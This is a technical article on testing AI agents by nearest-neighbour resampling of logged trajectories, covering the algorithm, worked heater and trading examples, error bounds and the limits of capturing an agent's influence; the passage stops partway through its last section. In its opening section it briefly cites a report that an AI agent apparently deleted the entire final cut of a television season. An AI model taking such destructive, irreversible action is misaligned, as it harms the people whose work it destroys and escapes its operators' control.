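# Testing AI agents on nearest-neighbour resampling of logged data, and what it misses of the agent's own influence

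## How logged trajectories are resampled into a test environment

Nearest-neighbour resampling is a method for testing a decision-making program, called the agent, on records of past interactions instead of on the real system. The agent observes a situation and chooses an action. A simulator then searches the records for situations similar to the current one, picks one, and continues from what happened next on that earlier occasion. As these steps repeat, the recorded fragments form a new trajectory (a sequence of situations, actions and outcomes) that never took place as a whole. Researchers have used the method to simulate river flows, control problems and a futures market.

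Resampling logged data avoids trials on the real system, which can be expensive or dangerous. Giegrich, Oomen and Reisinger (2024), in *Limit Order Book Simulation and Trade Evaluation with K-Nearest-Neighbor Resampling*, point out that testing a trading strategy live can cause large losses or a disorderly market, while historical market data are plentiful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, imagine a water treatment plant whose owner has logs from the human operators and wants a learning program to take over the pumps and chemical dosing. The program's settings have to be chosen, and trying bad ones on the live plant could cause a serious failure. Mistakes by live agents can also be hard to undo. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an AI agent had apparently deleted the whole final cut of a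 forthcoming Swedish reality series.

### Logs, policies and off-policy evaluation

HeartSteps, a mobile-health programme that suggests walks to people, illustrates these terms. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the first trial decided at random, with 60–40 probabilities, whether to send a suggestion at each decision time. It recorded the time of day, the location, the weather and the person's recent activity, and then the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

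The log is the stored record of such interactions and consists of transitions. A transition is one recorded interaction, made up of the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The state is the recorded description of the situation (here time, place, weather and activity), and the reward is a number that scores the outcome (here the step count). The behaviour policy is whatever rule or people chose the logged actions, which in this trial was a weighted coin. The target policy is the decision rule of the agent under test, such as suggesting walks only in dry weather.

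Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a target policy would perform from data produced by a different policy. The quantity of interest is usually the expected total reward over $T$ steps,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) recommends it for cases where a controlled experiment with the new policy would be impractical or unethical. It can also serve as a gate before deployment. On the account in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a narrow confidence interval that lies above the behaviour policy's own value speaks for deploying, while a wide one means that the data cannot support a confident verdict.

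The classical estimator, importance sampling, keeps whole recorded episodes and reweights them. If $G_m$ is the total reward of episode $m$, and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, the estimate from $M$ episodes is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{w_1 G_1 + \dots + w_M G_M}{M}, \qquad w_m = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(u_{m,t} \mid x_{m,t})}{\pi_b(u_{m,t} \mid x_{m,t})},$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of episode $m$, $x$ stands for states and $u$ for actions. Episodes that the target policy would have been likely to produce count for more. The trouble is the product. As the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains, the weight falls to zero when the new policy proposes a different control from the recorded one, so policies that disagree with the log get uninformative estimates. The formula also requires the probabilities with which the behaviour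 policy acted, and for human operators nobody has those. Nearest-neighbour resampling avoids both difficulties by cutting the episodes into single transitions and accepting near matches.

### The algorithm

*K-Nearest-Neighbor Resampling for Off-Policy Evaluation in Stochastic Control* (Giegrich, Oomen and Reisinger, 2023) gives a procedure that requires a log, a target policy, a measure of distance between state-action pairs, and a number $K$ of neighbours.

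1. Draw a start state.
2. Ask the agent for its action in the current state.
3. Find the $K$ recorded transitions whose state and action lie closest to the current state and the agent's action.
4. Pick one of the $K$ at random, each with equal probability.
5. Add its recorded reward to the running total, and make its recorded next state the current state.
6. Go back to step 2 until the path is long enough.
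7. Build many such paths and average their totals.

The average is the estimate of $J(\pi)$. Every reward and every state after the start really occurred. The only approximation is the jump at step 3, from the state the path has reached to a similar state from which the log can continue.

A room with a heater gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Its log has six entries, each giving the temperature, the heater setting and the next temperature: (18.1, on, 19.2), (19.0, on, 20.1), (20.2, on, 21.0), (18.9, off, 18.0), (20.0, off, 19.1) and (21.2, off, 20.3). The room starts at 19.4, and the agent turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 20. Here $K = 2$, and only entries with the heater setting the agent chose can match. The reward at each step is minus the distance of the new temperature from 20, so a path's penalty is the sum of those distances.

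At 19.4 the agent turns the heater on. The three heater-on entries are 1.3, 0.4 and 0.8 degrees away, so the two nearest are those at 19.0 and 20.2, and the next temperature is either 20.1 or 21.0. The agent then switches the heater off, because both temperatures are above 20. From 20.1, the two nearest heater-off entries are those at 20.0 (0.1 away) and 21.2 (1.1 away). From 21.0, the same two entries are nearest, at distances of 1.0 and 0.2. There are therefore four equally likely paths.

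| First match | Second match | Temperatures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0, on | 20.0, off | 19.4 → 20.1 → 19.1 | 1.0 |
| 19.0, on | 21.2, off | 19.4 → 20.1 → 20.3 | 0.4 |
| 20.2, on | 21.2, off | 19.4 → 21.0 → 20.3 | 1.3 |
| 20.2, on | 20.0, off | 19.4 → 21.0 → 19.1 | 1.9 |

The average penalty is 1.15, so the estimated value of the agent's rule over two steps is −1.15.

Two of these paths look wrong. In one, the room warms from 20.1 to 20.3 with the heater off. In another, it cools by 1.9 degrees in a single step, although it cools by exactly 0.9 in every heater-off entry in the log. Both errors come from poor matches, because with three entries per setting, the second-nearest neighbour can be more than a degree away. A larger log or a smaller $K$ would shrink the jumps, but a smaller $K$ would also produce fewer distinct continuations and capture less of the environment's natural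 randomness. People usually choose $K$ by rule of thumb. Giegrich and colleagues use 20 with about 12 million market transitions, and Zhao and colleagues use 3 by default.

Zhao and colleagues favour closer neighbours by sampling neighbour $i$, at distance $d_i$, with probability proportional to $1 - d_i/\sum_j d_j$. In the room, this raises the chance of drawing the entry at 19.0 at the first step from a half to two-thirds. The combined probability of the two odd-looking paths falls from one in two to one in nine, and the average penalty changes only slightly, to 1.10.

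The distance measure must be chosen as carefully as $K$, since it determines which cases count as similar. Temperatures are easy to compare, but in a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall may be very close in a straight line and still lead to quite different places. Zhao and colleagues therefore first map states into a learned representation that puts states with similar futures near each other. If even the nearest recorded state-action pair is beyond a set cut-off, their simulator ends the episode and assigns it a default return, the lowest in the data set, on the pessimistic assumption that an action without close precedent in the log turns out badly. Such gaps are a problem of coverage, the extent to which the log contains the state-action pairs that the target policy will reach. If the room's agent could also choose "full power", the six entries would not cover that choice.

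### Two ways for an action to enter

The simulator matches both the state and the action. In the room example, it searches the log for times when the temperature was similar and the heater had the same setting. When the action is continuous, as with a heater dial, a common distance measure is the difference between the states plus the difference between the actions.

Matching the action requires no knowledge of how the heater works. It assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar consequences, and that the behaviour policy took such actions often enough for the log to contain examples. When both assumptions hold, the recorded next state includes the environment's response, even the parts nobody has thought to model. Matching gives nothing useful for an agent whose actions differ in kind from the logged ones.

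In their market simulator, Giegrich and colleagues apply the agent's action to the state first, then match on the resulting state alone. The state is a snapshot of the limit order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts at the best price and 150 at the next, and the agent buys 120. The simulator removes the 100 and then 20 of the 150, leaving none at the best price and 130 at the next. It then searches the log for books that resemble this depleted one, picks one of the $K$ nearest, and moves to the book that followed it 250 order-book events later. An event is any change to the book, so 250 events take less clock time in busy periods. The simulator likewise subtracts volume for cancelled orders and adds it for new limit orders.

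The recorded next book replaces the current one, while the price moves by the recorded change, so a path that starts at one price level can use data from a day when the market was at another. This explicitly assumes that the price level doesn't affect how the book evolves. In the room example, if the simulator had added the recorded change in temperature instead of adopting the recorded temperature, all four paths would have fallen by 0.9 after the heater went off, and neither oddity would have appeared. But a room's temperature does affect how fast it loses heat, at least in a real building, so the assumption is safer for some variables than for others.

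If the tester applies the agent's action to the current state before looking up the nearest neighbour, the log need not contain that action, but the tester must know its immediate effect from another source. In the room example, suppose the tester knows that the heater adds 2 degrees at once, after which the room cools as usual. Heating at 19.4 degrees then gives 21.4. The nearest heater-off entry is at 21.2, and it gives a next temperature of 20.3, close to the 20.1 from the nearest heater-on entry. A log of a room that was never heated would have been enough for this lookup, but the tester could not have got the 2-degree figure from it.

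The simulator also treats an order book that the agent has depleted as equivalent to a recorded book that came to look that way for other reasons, which assumes that the market responds to both alike. The exchange's rules fix the immediate effect of a purchase on the standing offers, but no rule fixes how other traders respond afterwards.

### Plain replay and fitted models

Plain replay is the crudest way to test on a log. It plays back one recorded sequence unchanged, whatever the agent does. Replaying the room's entry (19.0, on, 20.1) gives a next temperature of 20.1 even if the agent has turned the heater off. The agent's results can still depend on its choices, since we can calculate what a portfolio would have earned on a replayed price series, but the environment cannot react to those choices.

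That is exactly right for exogenous variables, which the agent's actions do not affect. A thermostat does not change the outdoor weather, for example, so a recorded winter is about as realistic a test winter as one could want. Some simulators therefore handle these variables separately from the ones the agent affects. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) describes a simulator for comparing capacity plans that replays the historical exogenous sequences and uses a learned model for the variables that the plans affect. The guarantees for its counterfactual estimates require replayable exogenous sequences and a well enough calibrated learned model.

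A fitted dynamics model replaces the log with an equation or a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In robotics, for example, *BWM* (2026) presents a learned simulator that generates the future camera observations a robot's actions would lead to. Researchers use it to rank candidate control policies before trying any on hardware. Unlike a resampler, such a model can predict outcomes for state-action pairs missing from the log, but the accuracy of those predictions depends on how well the model extrapolates.

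Zhao and colleagues prefer nearest-neighbour resampling to fitted models mainly for long simulations. Neural networks can predict states that do not exist, and feeding those predictions back in can produce less and less plausible ones. Model-based learning might run a model for 100 steps, but Zhao and colleagues simulate an agent's whole learning period, which takes thousands. A kernel density model (which smooths between recorded points) stays near the data, but it might still place a maze-walker inside a wall. A resampler avoids both problems because each step lands on a state from the log. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories*, add that fitted function approximators behave as black boxes, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about the policies derived from them.

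A nearest-neighbour resampler is still a model, and like many fitted models it has the weakness of generating the next state from the current state and action alone. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes that this treats the environment as stationary (its workings do not change over time) and Markovian (the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future). The simulator cannot match on hidden state, which is anything that affects what happens next but is not in the recorded state, such as an open window in the room.

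Some related methods use only exact matches. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulator that keeps a separate queue of recorded transitions for each exact combination of state and action. This removes the error from imperfect matches, but it only suits problems with a small, finite set of states. In the room example, with temperatures given to one decimal place, the agent would have stopped at the start because no log entry begins at 19.4.

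### From river flows to policy evaluation

The resampling idea comes from hydrology. In *A nearest neighbor bootstrap for resampling hydrologic time series*, Lall and Sharma (1996) wanted to generate artificial streamflow records in which each month's flow still depended on earlier flows. An ordinary bootstrap loses this dependence because it draws past values at random with replacement. Hydrologists usually fitted a time-series model instead, which meant assuming a form for the dependence (such as linear) and for the distribution (often Gaussian). Lall and Sharma thought these choices were often ad hoc, and resampling from the nearest neighbours of the current flow required neither. They showed that the method worked on synthetic series from linear and nonlinear models, and on monthly streamflows whose distributions were lopsided or had two peaks.

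Later work loosened the restriction to recorded values. *Modified K-NN Model for Stochastic Streamflow Simulation* (Prairie, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2006) fits a smooth curve for the expected flow given the previous one. It resamples only the deviation from that curve, from a neighbouring occasion, and adds it to the expected flow. The simulation can therefore produce flows that never occurred in the record.

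Artificial flows are useful for testing decisions. *simulation daily flow data using stochastic nonparametric model k nearest neighbor* (2018) uses 500 resampled daily sequences, each 39 years long like the original record, to check an optimised guide curve, which prescribes how much water a reservoir should hold at each time of year. The resampling includes no actions and doesn't need to, because what the reservoir's operators do with the water that arrives does not alter how much rain falls upstream. Giegrich and colleagues observe that the hydrological literature does not consider interventions.

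Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010) brought resampling to policy evaluation in *Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation*. They joined one-step transitions into what they called broken trajectories, and chose each transition by reference to the policy under test, so the agent's action now helped to determine what happened next. Their algorithm always takes the nearest transition not yet used, with no $K$ and no random pick. Because no transition is reused, the random disturbances in different paths stay independent of each other.

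In the room example, the 2010 algorithm first produces 19.4 → 20.1 → 19.1, then 19.4 → 21.0 → 20.3 from the remaining entries. These happen to be the two sensible-looking paths of the four, and their average penalty is again 1.15. A third path stops at 19.2 because the agent chooses to heat and no heater-on entry remains. The 2023 version by Giegrich and colleagues puts each transition back after use and picks at random among $K$ neighbours. The log then never runs out, separate paths can run in parallel, and the search can use a fast tree structure. Computing time grows roughly as $K n \log n$ in the number of recorded episodes $n$, against $n^2$ for the older method. Both versions have mathematical results on their error, which hold under conditions on the log and the environment.

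### The agent's influence

An agent's influence is the difference between what the environment does when the agent acts in it and what it would have done without the agent. The hydrologists could ignore this influence because a reservoir rule has practically no effect on the river, but it becomes a problem when actions are included in the resampling. In a market, the influence includes market impact, the price change caused by a trader's own orders, and for a large trader it may determine whether a strategy makes money.

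The room example shows how a resampler can reproduce an agent's influence. Heating at 19.4 leads to 20.1 or 21.0, an average of 20.55. If the agent had left the heater off, the two nearest heater-off entries (at 18.9 and 20.0) would have led to 18.0 or 19.1, an average of 18.55. The simulated influence of the agent's first action is therefore 2.0 degrees, which is believable because heated entries in the log gain 0.8 to 1.1 degrees and unheated ones lose 0.9. Plain replay would have put the influence at zero. The resampler gets it about right because the log contains both heater settings at similar temperatures and the heater affects the one variable that the state records.

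The people in the room may learn that the new agent keeps it warm and start leaving the door open. This is adaptation, a lasting change in how others in the environment behave because the agent has been deployed. A log recorded before deployment has no entries from that period, so a search for similar temperatures will keep returning entries recorded with the door shut. The simulator then reproduces the heater's effect on the temperature but misses the agent's effect on the occupants. How much of an agent's influence the simulator misses, and when that is too much to ignore, depends on the log, what the state records and the agent under test.

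## What has been proved about the method

Researchers have proved two main results about nearest-neighbour resampling. One, from 2010, caps the error for a log of any given size, though the cap is usually far too loose to be useful. The other, from 2023, shows that the error shrinks to zero as the log grows, but not how fast. Both rest on assumptions about the log and the environment. Where those assumptions hold, the simulator reproduces all of the agent's influence as the log grows without limit.

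### An error bound for a finite log

Fonteneau and colleagues describe the environment with two unknown functions, $f$ and $\rho$. Taking action $u$ in state $x$ leads to the next state $f(x,u,w)$ and earns the reward $\rho(x,u,w)$, where $w$ is a random disturbance, such as a draught in the room with the heater. The policy under test gives the action $u = h(t,x)$ at step $t$. The log holds $n$ transitions.

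Their 2010 estimator, model-free Monte Carlo, imitates ordinary Monte Carlo, in which a tester runs a known simulator $p$ times and averages the total rewards. Here the $p$ paths consist of nearest unused transitions from the log. If $r_{i,t}$ is the recorded reward at step $t$ of path $i$, the estimate is

$$M_p = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_{i,t}.$$

Each transition serves only once, so the log must contain at least $pT$ of them.

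The accuracy depends on how densely the log fills the space of state-action pairs. The $k$-dispersion, $\alpha_k$, measures this as the largest distance from any possible pair to its $k$-th nearest logged pair. Suppose the room always stays between 18 and 22 degrees, and only entries with the same heater setting count as near. The six-entry log then has a 1-dispersion of 1.8, because a room at 22 degrees with the heater on is 1.8 degrees from the closest heater-on entry, and every other possible pair has a closer match.

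Three Lipschitz constants limit how sharply things can change. If the state and action together shift by a distance $d$, the next state shifts by at most $L_f d$ under the same disturbance, and the reward by at most $L_\rho d$. If the state alone shifts by $d$, the policy's action shifts by at most $L_h d$. The bias, which is the gap between the true value $J$ and the estimator's average over fresh draws of the disturbances, then satisfies

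$$|J - \mathbb{E}[M_p]| \le C\,\alpha_{pT}, \qquad C = L_\rho \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} q^i, \qquad q = L_f(1+L_h).$$

The $pT$-dispersion appears because the algorithm removes each transition after using it. By the last step of the last path, it has removed $pT-1$ transitions. In the worst case, these were the closest to the current pair, so the algorithm has to use the $pT$-th nearest.

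The constant $C$ comes from following a single mismatch forward. Suppose the chosen transition lies a distance $\alpha$ from the pair the path needs. Its reward is off by at most $L_\rho\alpha$ and its next state by at most $L_f\alpha$. The policy reacts to that state, so its next action is off by up to $L_h$ times as much again, and the next state-action pair by up to $L_f(1+L_h)\alpha$, or $q\alpha$. One step later the error can be $q^2\alpha$, and so on to the end of the path. Every step also adds a new mismatch with its own consequences, and $C$ is the sum of them all. With $L_\rho = 1$ it takes these values:

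| $q$ | $C$ for 15 steps | $C$ for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 58 |
| 1 | 120 | 465 |
| 2 | 65,519 | 2,147,483,616 |

When $q$ is below 1, the environment and the policy together damp errors, and $C$ grows roughly in proportion to path length. When $q = 1$, $C$ grows with the square of path length, and when $q$ is above 1, $C$ grows exponentially.

The variance has a similar bound,

$$\mathrm{Var}(M_p) \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p}} + 2C\alpha_{pT}\right)^2,$$

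where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward between real runs. With a very dense log this is close to $\sigma^2/p$, the variance that a perfect simulator would give. More paths average out more noise, but they also use up more of the log and push later matches further away, so adding paths eventually makes the estimate worse.

Fonteneau and colleagues call these bounds "quite conservative". Their test problem has one state variable, one action and 15 steps, and its constants are $q \approx 2.36$ and $C \approx 47{,}000$. For ten paths built from 10,000 evenly spaced transitions, the bound on the bias exceeds 10,000, although the expected total reward cannot be more than 2.4. The estimator still did well on this problem.

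The bound is loose partly because its constants ignore the direction of each effect. Suppose the room has a heater dial instead of a switch, one extra degree now leaves 0.9 of a degree at the next step, and turning the dial up by one unit adds 2 degrees. A policy that turns the dial down by half a unit for each extra degree has $L_f = 2$ and $L_h = 0.5$, so $q = 3$. The bound therefore allows errors to triple at every step, but they actually shrink to a tenth of their size. A path that is one degree too warm keeps 0.9 of that degree, but the policy removes a full degree, which leaves the path 0.1 of a degree too cool. Feedback control often works this way, so a worst case of exponential growth is a poor guide to how errors behave under a stable controller.

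 The original on/off thermostat is outside the theorem altogether, since its action jumps at 20 degrees and no finite $L_h$ covers a jump.

### Consistency for whole episodes

The 2010 analysis takes the logged state-action pairs as fixed and treats each disturbance as a separate random draw. Real logs seldom fit that description because they usually contain whole episodes, in which the outcome of one step is the starting point of the next. If a draught cools the room at eleven o'clock, the noon entry begins at a lower temperature. The recorded states therefore carry information about the recorded disturbances, and a proof cannot hold the states fixed while redrawing the disturbances.

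Giegrich and colleagues proved their 2023 theorem for logs of this kind. Their estimator $\hat{J}_n$ picks at random among $K$ neighbours and may use a transition again. Under the assumptions discussed below, its mean squared error vanishes as the number of episodes $n$ grows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{J}_n(\pi) - J(\pi))^2\big] \to 0 \quad\text{when}\quad K \to \infty \ \text{ and } \ K/n \to 0.$$

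As the log grows, $K$ has to rise because the environment is random. With $K = 20$ and a single start state, the first step can lead to only 20 recorded next states, however long the log is. If the outcome of that step has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 20 neighbours has a standard error of about 0.22, which simulating more paths cannot reduce. $K/n$ has to fall because the neighbours must keep getting closer. A tester who always used the nearest 1% of the log would keep averaging over the same wide region however much data arrived.

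The proof generalises Stone's theorem, a standard result on averaging over nearby data points, and has three steps. The first step shows that, for a single transition, the average outcome among the $K$ neighbours approaches the true expected outcome at the pair in question as the log grows, even when the transitions come from episodes. The second step extends this result to the target policy. Stone's theorem controls the average error over the places where the data lie, but the target policy visits those places in different proportions, so this step requires coverage. The third step links the transitions into a path. Because the path has a fixed number of steps, the combined effect of the errors vanishes if the error from each step vanishes.

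Reusing transitions makes the theory harder, because the same disturbance can appear in several paths, but it also makes the 2023 version faster, because no path depends on which transitions earlier paths used. For the 2010 algorithm, Fonteneau and colleagues give a running time proportional to $n$, $p$ and $T$, which becomes $n^2$ if the number of paths grows in proportion to $n$. With reuse, and with $K$ growing as the fourth root of $n$, the running time is about $n^{1.25}\log n$. For a million episodes, that is roughly two thousand times less than $n^2$, ignoring constant factors.

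### What the assumptions mean for the agent's influence

The recorded state must be Markovian, with no hidden state, so it has to reflect any effect of the agent that lasts beyond one step. For example, a heater warms the walls as well as the air, and the walls release that heat for hours. If the log records the wall temperature, the next search will find rooms with similarly warm walls, and the simulated path will keep that part of the agent's influence.

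Given the state, the logged action must also be unrelated to the disturbance. In HeartSteps, a weighted coin chose whether to send a suggestion, which guarantees this. Human operators satisfy it only if the state includes everything relevant that they were reacting to. This assumption is what entitles a tester to treat the difference between heated and unheated entries as the effect of the heater. (Some methods relax it: *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) derives an error bound for a different estimator when hidden factors did affect the logged actions.)

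The 2010 paper makes a stronger assumption, that the distribution of the disturbance does not depend on the state or the action. This is less restrictive than it sounds. If draughts are stronger in a warm room, one can still write the next temperature as a function of the state, the action and a random number with a fixed distribution, and let the function make the draughts stronger. But that function must satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Fonteneau and colleagues left the general case to future work.

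Continuity means that similar actions in similar states have similar consequences. A tester can then estimate the effect of setting a dial to 3.1 from logged entries at 3.0 and 3.2. An effect that appears only past a threshold, such as a fuse blowing at full power, is harder to estimate from neighbours below the threshold.

Coverage requires logged transitions near every state-action pair that the target policy will reach, and more of them as the log grows. The log must therefore cover the states that the agent's actions lead to, as well as the actions themselves. An agent with more influence over its state can move further from the states common in the log. For example, an agent that heats for ten steps in a row pushes the room to temperatures that a more sparing operator may never have reached, and the log must include transitions from those temperatures too.

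Park, Moon and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss*, study how well any method can learn the distribution of outcomes that follows a given situation. They point out that a situation with probability around $1/n$ has a substantial chance of being absent from $n$ independent records (about 37% if the probability is exactly $1/n$). Its absence hardly affects the average error if the situation stays as rare as it was when the log was collected. But a target policy that steers towards the situation makes it common, and its absence from the log then matters a great deal.

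The last assumption is that deployment does not change the law of motion, the rule by which states and actions produce next states. This rule can include other people's behaviour. If the occupants always open a window above 22 degrees, the log shows temperatures falling from there, and the simulated room will cool in the same way when an agent overheats it. The assumption only rules out adaptation, meaning a change in the occupants' habits.

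### Why the influence is recovered in the limit

The agent's influence is the difference between the outcome with the agent and the outcome without it. The outcome without the agent also comes from a policy, such as leaving the heater off. If the log covers both policies, a tester can run the resampler once for each and subtract. Under the assumptions above, both estimates converge to the truth, so their difference does too.

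The reward in the theorem can be any recorded quantity that meets the conditions, so a tester can replace the agent's reward with the room's temperature at step ten or the electricity used by the whole building. The resampler then estimates how the agent changes the environment, including effects that the agent's designers never thought about. The tester doesn't need a model of how heat moves through the walls or why people open windows.

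Neither plain replay nor a fitted model is guaranteed to become accurate as the log grows. Plain replay assumes that the agent has no influence on the recorded environment, and more data does not correct this. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, trace the bias of testing a policy in a learned model to missing data and to models of the wrong form. If the true dynamics are outside the class of models considered, the estimate converges to a wrong value. A nearest-neighbour resampler assumes no particular form for the dynamics, so under the theorem's assumptions its only bias comes from missing data and shrinks as the log grows.

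The argument applies directly to resamplers that match on both state and action. For the market simulator, which changes the order book before the lookup, the argument also requires the assumption that traders respond to a book the agent has depleted as they would to a recorded book that looks the same.

### The missing rate, and the cost of dimension

A consistency theorem does not bound the error for a log of a particular size, so a tester with 10,000 episodes cannot use it to decide whether the estimate is off by 1% or by 50%. The tester also cannot simply apply the bound that Hanna and colleagues derive for learned models. That bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of trajectories under the real system and under the model. With continuous states, this divergence is infinite for a resampler, because the resampler produces only recorded states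 and the real system almost never lands on exactly those.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this difficulty. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated outcomes to reproduce the real distribution, so near misses count as small errors. Bénézet, Cheng and Jaimungal (2024), in *Learning conditional distributions on continuous spaces*, use it to bound the error of nearest-neighbour estimates for a single step. Let $M$ be the number of independent transitions, $d$ the number of variables in the state-action pair, and $m$ the number in the next state. With the best choice of $K$, the expected error shrinks at least as fast as

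$$M^{-1/(d+2)} \ \text{ for } m = 1, \qquad M^{-1/(d+m)} \ \text{ for } m \ge 3,$$

and for $m = 2$ the first rate applies with an extra factor of $\ln M$. The error has two parts. Treating neighbours as if they were exact matches causes one, and having only $K$ outcomes from which to estimate a distribution causes the other. A larger $K$ increases the first and reduces the second.

Bénézet and colleagues could not establish whether these rates were the best possible. Park and colleagues have since proved that, for comparable problems, no method can improve on them without further assumptions, apart from a logarithmic factor at $m = 2$. If the outcomes have smooth probability densities, better rates are possible when $m$ is above 2, but a resampler that only returns recorded outcomes doesn't exploit that smoothness.

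Bénézet and colleagues assume some data in every region, and their bound then holds for any distribution of test situations. Park and colleagues make no such coverage assumption, but they measure the error under the distribution that produced the data. A target policy creates its own distribution of situations, so the error may be large in the situations it reaches even if the average error over the log's situations is small.

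Estimating an expected reward is easier than estimating a distribution of next states. The 2010 bound implies a rate for estimating the expected reward if the transitions fill the space evenly. Then $\alpha_{pT}$ grows as $(pT/n)^{1/d}$, and balancing it against the noise term $\sigma/\sqrt{p}$ gives a number of paths proportional to $n^{2/(d+2)}$ and an error proportional to $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. The dimension of the next state does not appear in this rate. But the constant $C$ still multiplies the error, and the calculation assumes that disturbances are independent and transitions are not reused.

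The same exponent appears in results on related learning algorithms. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, proved a finite-data guarantee for an algorithm that learns the value of each action from one continuous record, so dependence between transitions does not by itself rule out such a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the covering time, roughly how long the record takes to visit every region of the space. For a well-behaved system under random actions, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{d+3}$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the state alone. They also proved that at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$ samples are necessary. Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, reached the lower figure by keeping samples that the earlier algorithm discarded after each round.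 In their offline version, doubling the effective planning horizon multiplies the data requirement by $2^{d+2}$, as does halving the error.

If data are spread evenly over a unit cube, each extra variable multiplies by five the number of points needed for a box of side 0.2 to contain 20 of them on average. The table lists this number alongside the extra data needed to halve the error, according to the rates above. The last column is calculated with one of the $d$ variables as the action and the rest as the state.

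| Variables in the pair ($d$) | Points for 20 neighbours in the box | Extra data to halve the error of an expected reward | Extra data to halve the error of the next-state distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,500 | 32 times | somewhat over 32 times |
| 5 | 62,500 | 128 times | 512 times |
| 10 | about 195 million | 4,096 times | 524,288 times |

Even 12 million transitions would be sparse in a space of 20 independent variables. A box containing 20 neighbours would need a side of about 0.51, so the cases treated as similar would span about half the range of every variable. Neighbours are usually closer in real records, because the variables move together. If ten recorded prices nearly always rise and fall as one, the data lie close to a line, and neighbours are much nearer than they would be if the prices were independent.

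Recent theoretical work tries several ways around this limitation, each with its own restrictions. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a regression for the predictable part of each transition and resamples only the residuals, much as the modified streamflow method did. This approach is consistent and has a finite-sample guarantee, provided that the regression converges to the true dynamics across the whole state-action space. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) estimates a policy's value by kernel smoothing, with an error rate that contains no term for the dimension of the state. However, the number of available actions must grow slowly relative to the amount of data, and the method does not provide a simulated environment in which an agent could act.

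Another approach is to group similar states into cells. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) derives a policy-evaluation bound for this case and notes that smaller cells can make the states within them more alike but are harder to cover with data. The bound requires the tester to fix the cells in advance or fit them on separate data. A similar problem arises for resamplers that learn their distance measure from the log, such as the one by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. If the same transitions determine both which states count as similar and what happens next, a proof that assumes the distance was fixed in advance no longer applies. Learning the distance from a held-out part of the log would avoid this problem but leave fewer transitions to resample.

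## Why the agent's influence can be absent from the log

Part of an agent's influence can be missing from a resampled simulation for four reasons. The recorded state may omit something that carries the effect of earlier actions forward. The log may contain no cases like the agent's own, so the simulator uses milder ones instead. Whoever acted in the log may have relied on information that the log lacks, which statisticians call confounding. Other people may also adapt once the agent is in use. More data of the same kind fixes only the lack of similar cases, and only if the policy that produced the log sometimes does what the agent does. For the other three problems, a longer log makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

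A small trading example puts numbers on these errors. An agent sells one unit of an asset at each of ten steps. If $u_t$ is the amount sold at step $t$ (negative for a purchase), the price changes by

$$\Delta p_t = -u_t - 0.5\,u_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

Each sale lowers the price by 1 at once and by another 0.5 one step later. Over ten steps, the immediate effects add up to −10 and the delayed effects to −4.5, since the last sale's delayed effect comes after the tenth step. The true total is −14.5, all of it due to the agent, because the expected change without the agent would be zero.

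The log comes from other traders in the same market, whose orders average zero. At each step, the resampler finds logged orders similar to the agent's and adds the price change recorded with one of them to the running total. The table shows the resampler's average result with unlimited data.

| Logged orders | Matching on | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent over time | Current order | −10 |
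| Successive orders correlated at 0.5 | Current order | −12.5 |
| Either of the above | Current and previous order | −14.5 |
| Independent, never above 0.4 | Current order | −4 |
| Independent, never above 0.4 | Current and previous order | −5.8 |
| Independent, partly based on unrecorded bad news | Current order | −15 |
| Independent, partly based on unrecorded bad news | Current and previous order | −19.5 |

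### Effects that outlast the recorded state

A simulator that matches on the current order alone returns price changes that accompanied a logged sale of one unit. Each of those changes also includes the delayed effect of whatever order came before it in the log. The average is therefore

$$-1 - 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[u_{t-1} \mid u_t = 1],$$

where the expectation is the average logged order just before a sale of one unit. If logged orders are independent and average zero, this expectation is zero, and the simulator gives −1 per step. It reproduces the whole immediate effect and none of the delayed one. The delayed effect is in the log, after every sale, but nothing in the state tells the simulator that the agent has just sold.

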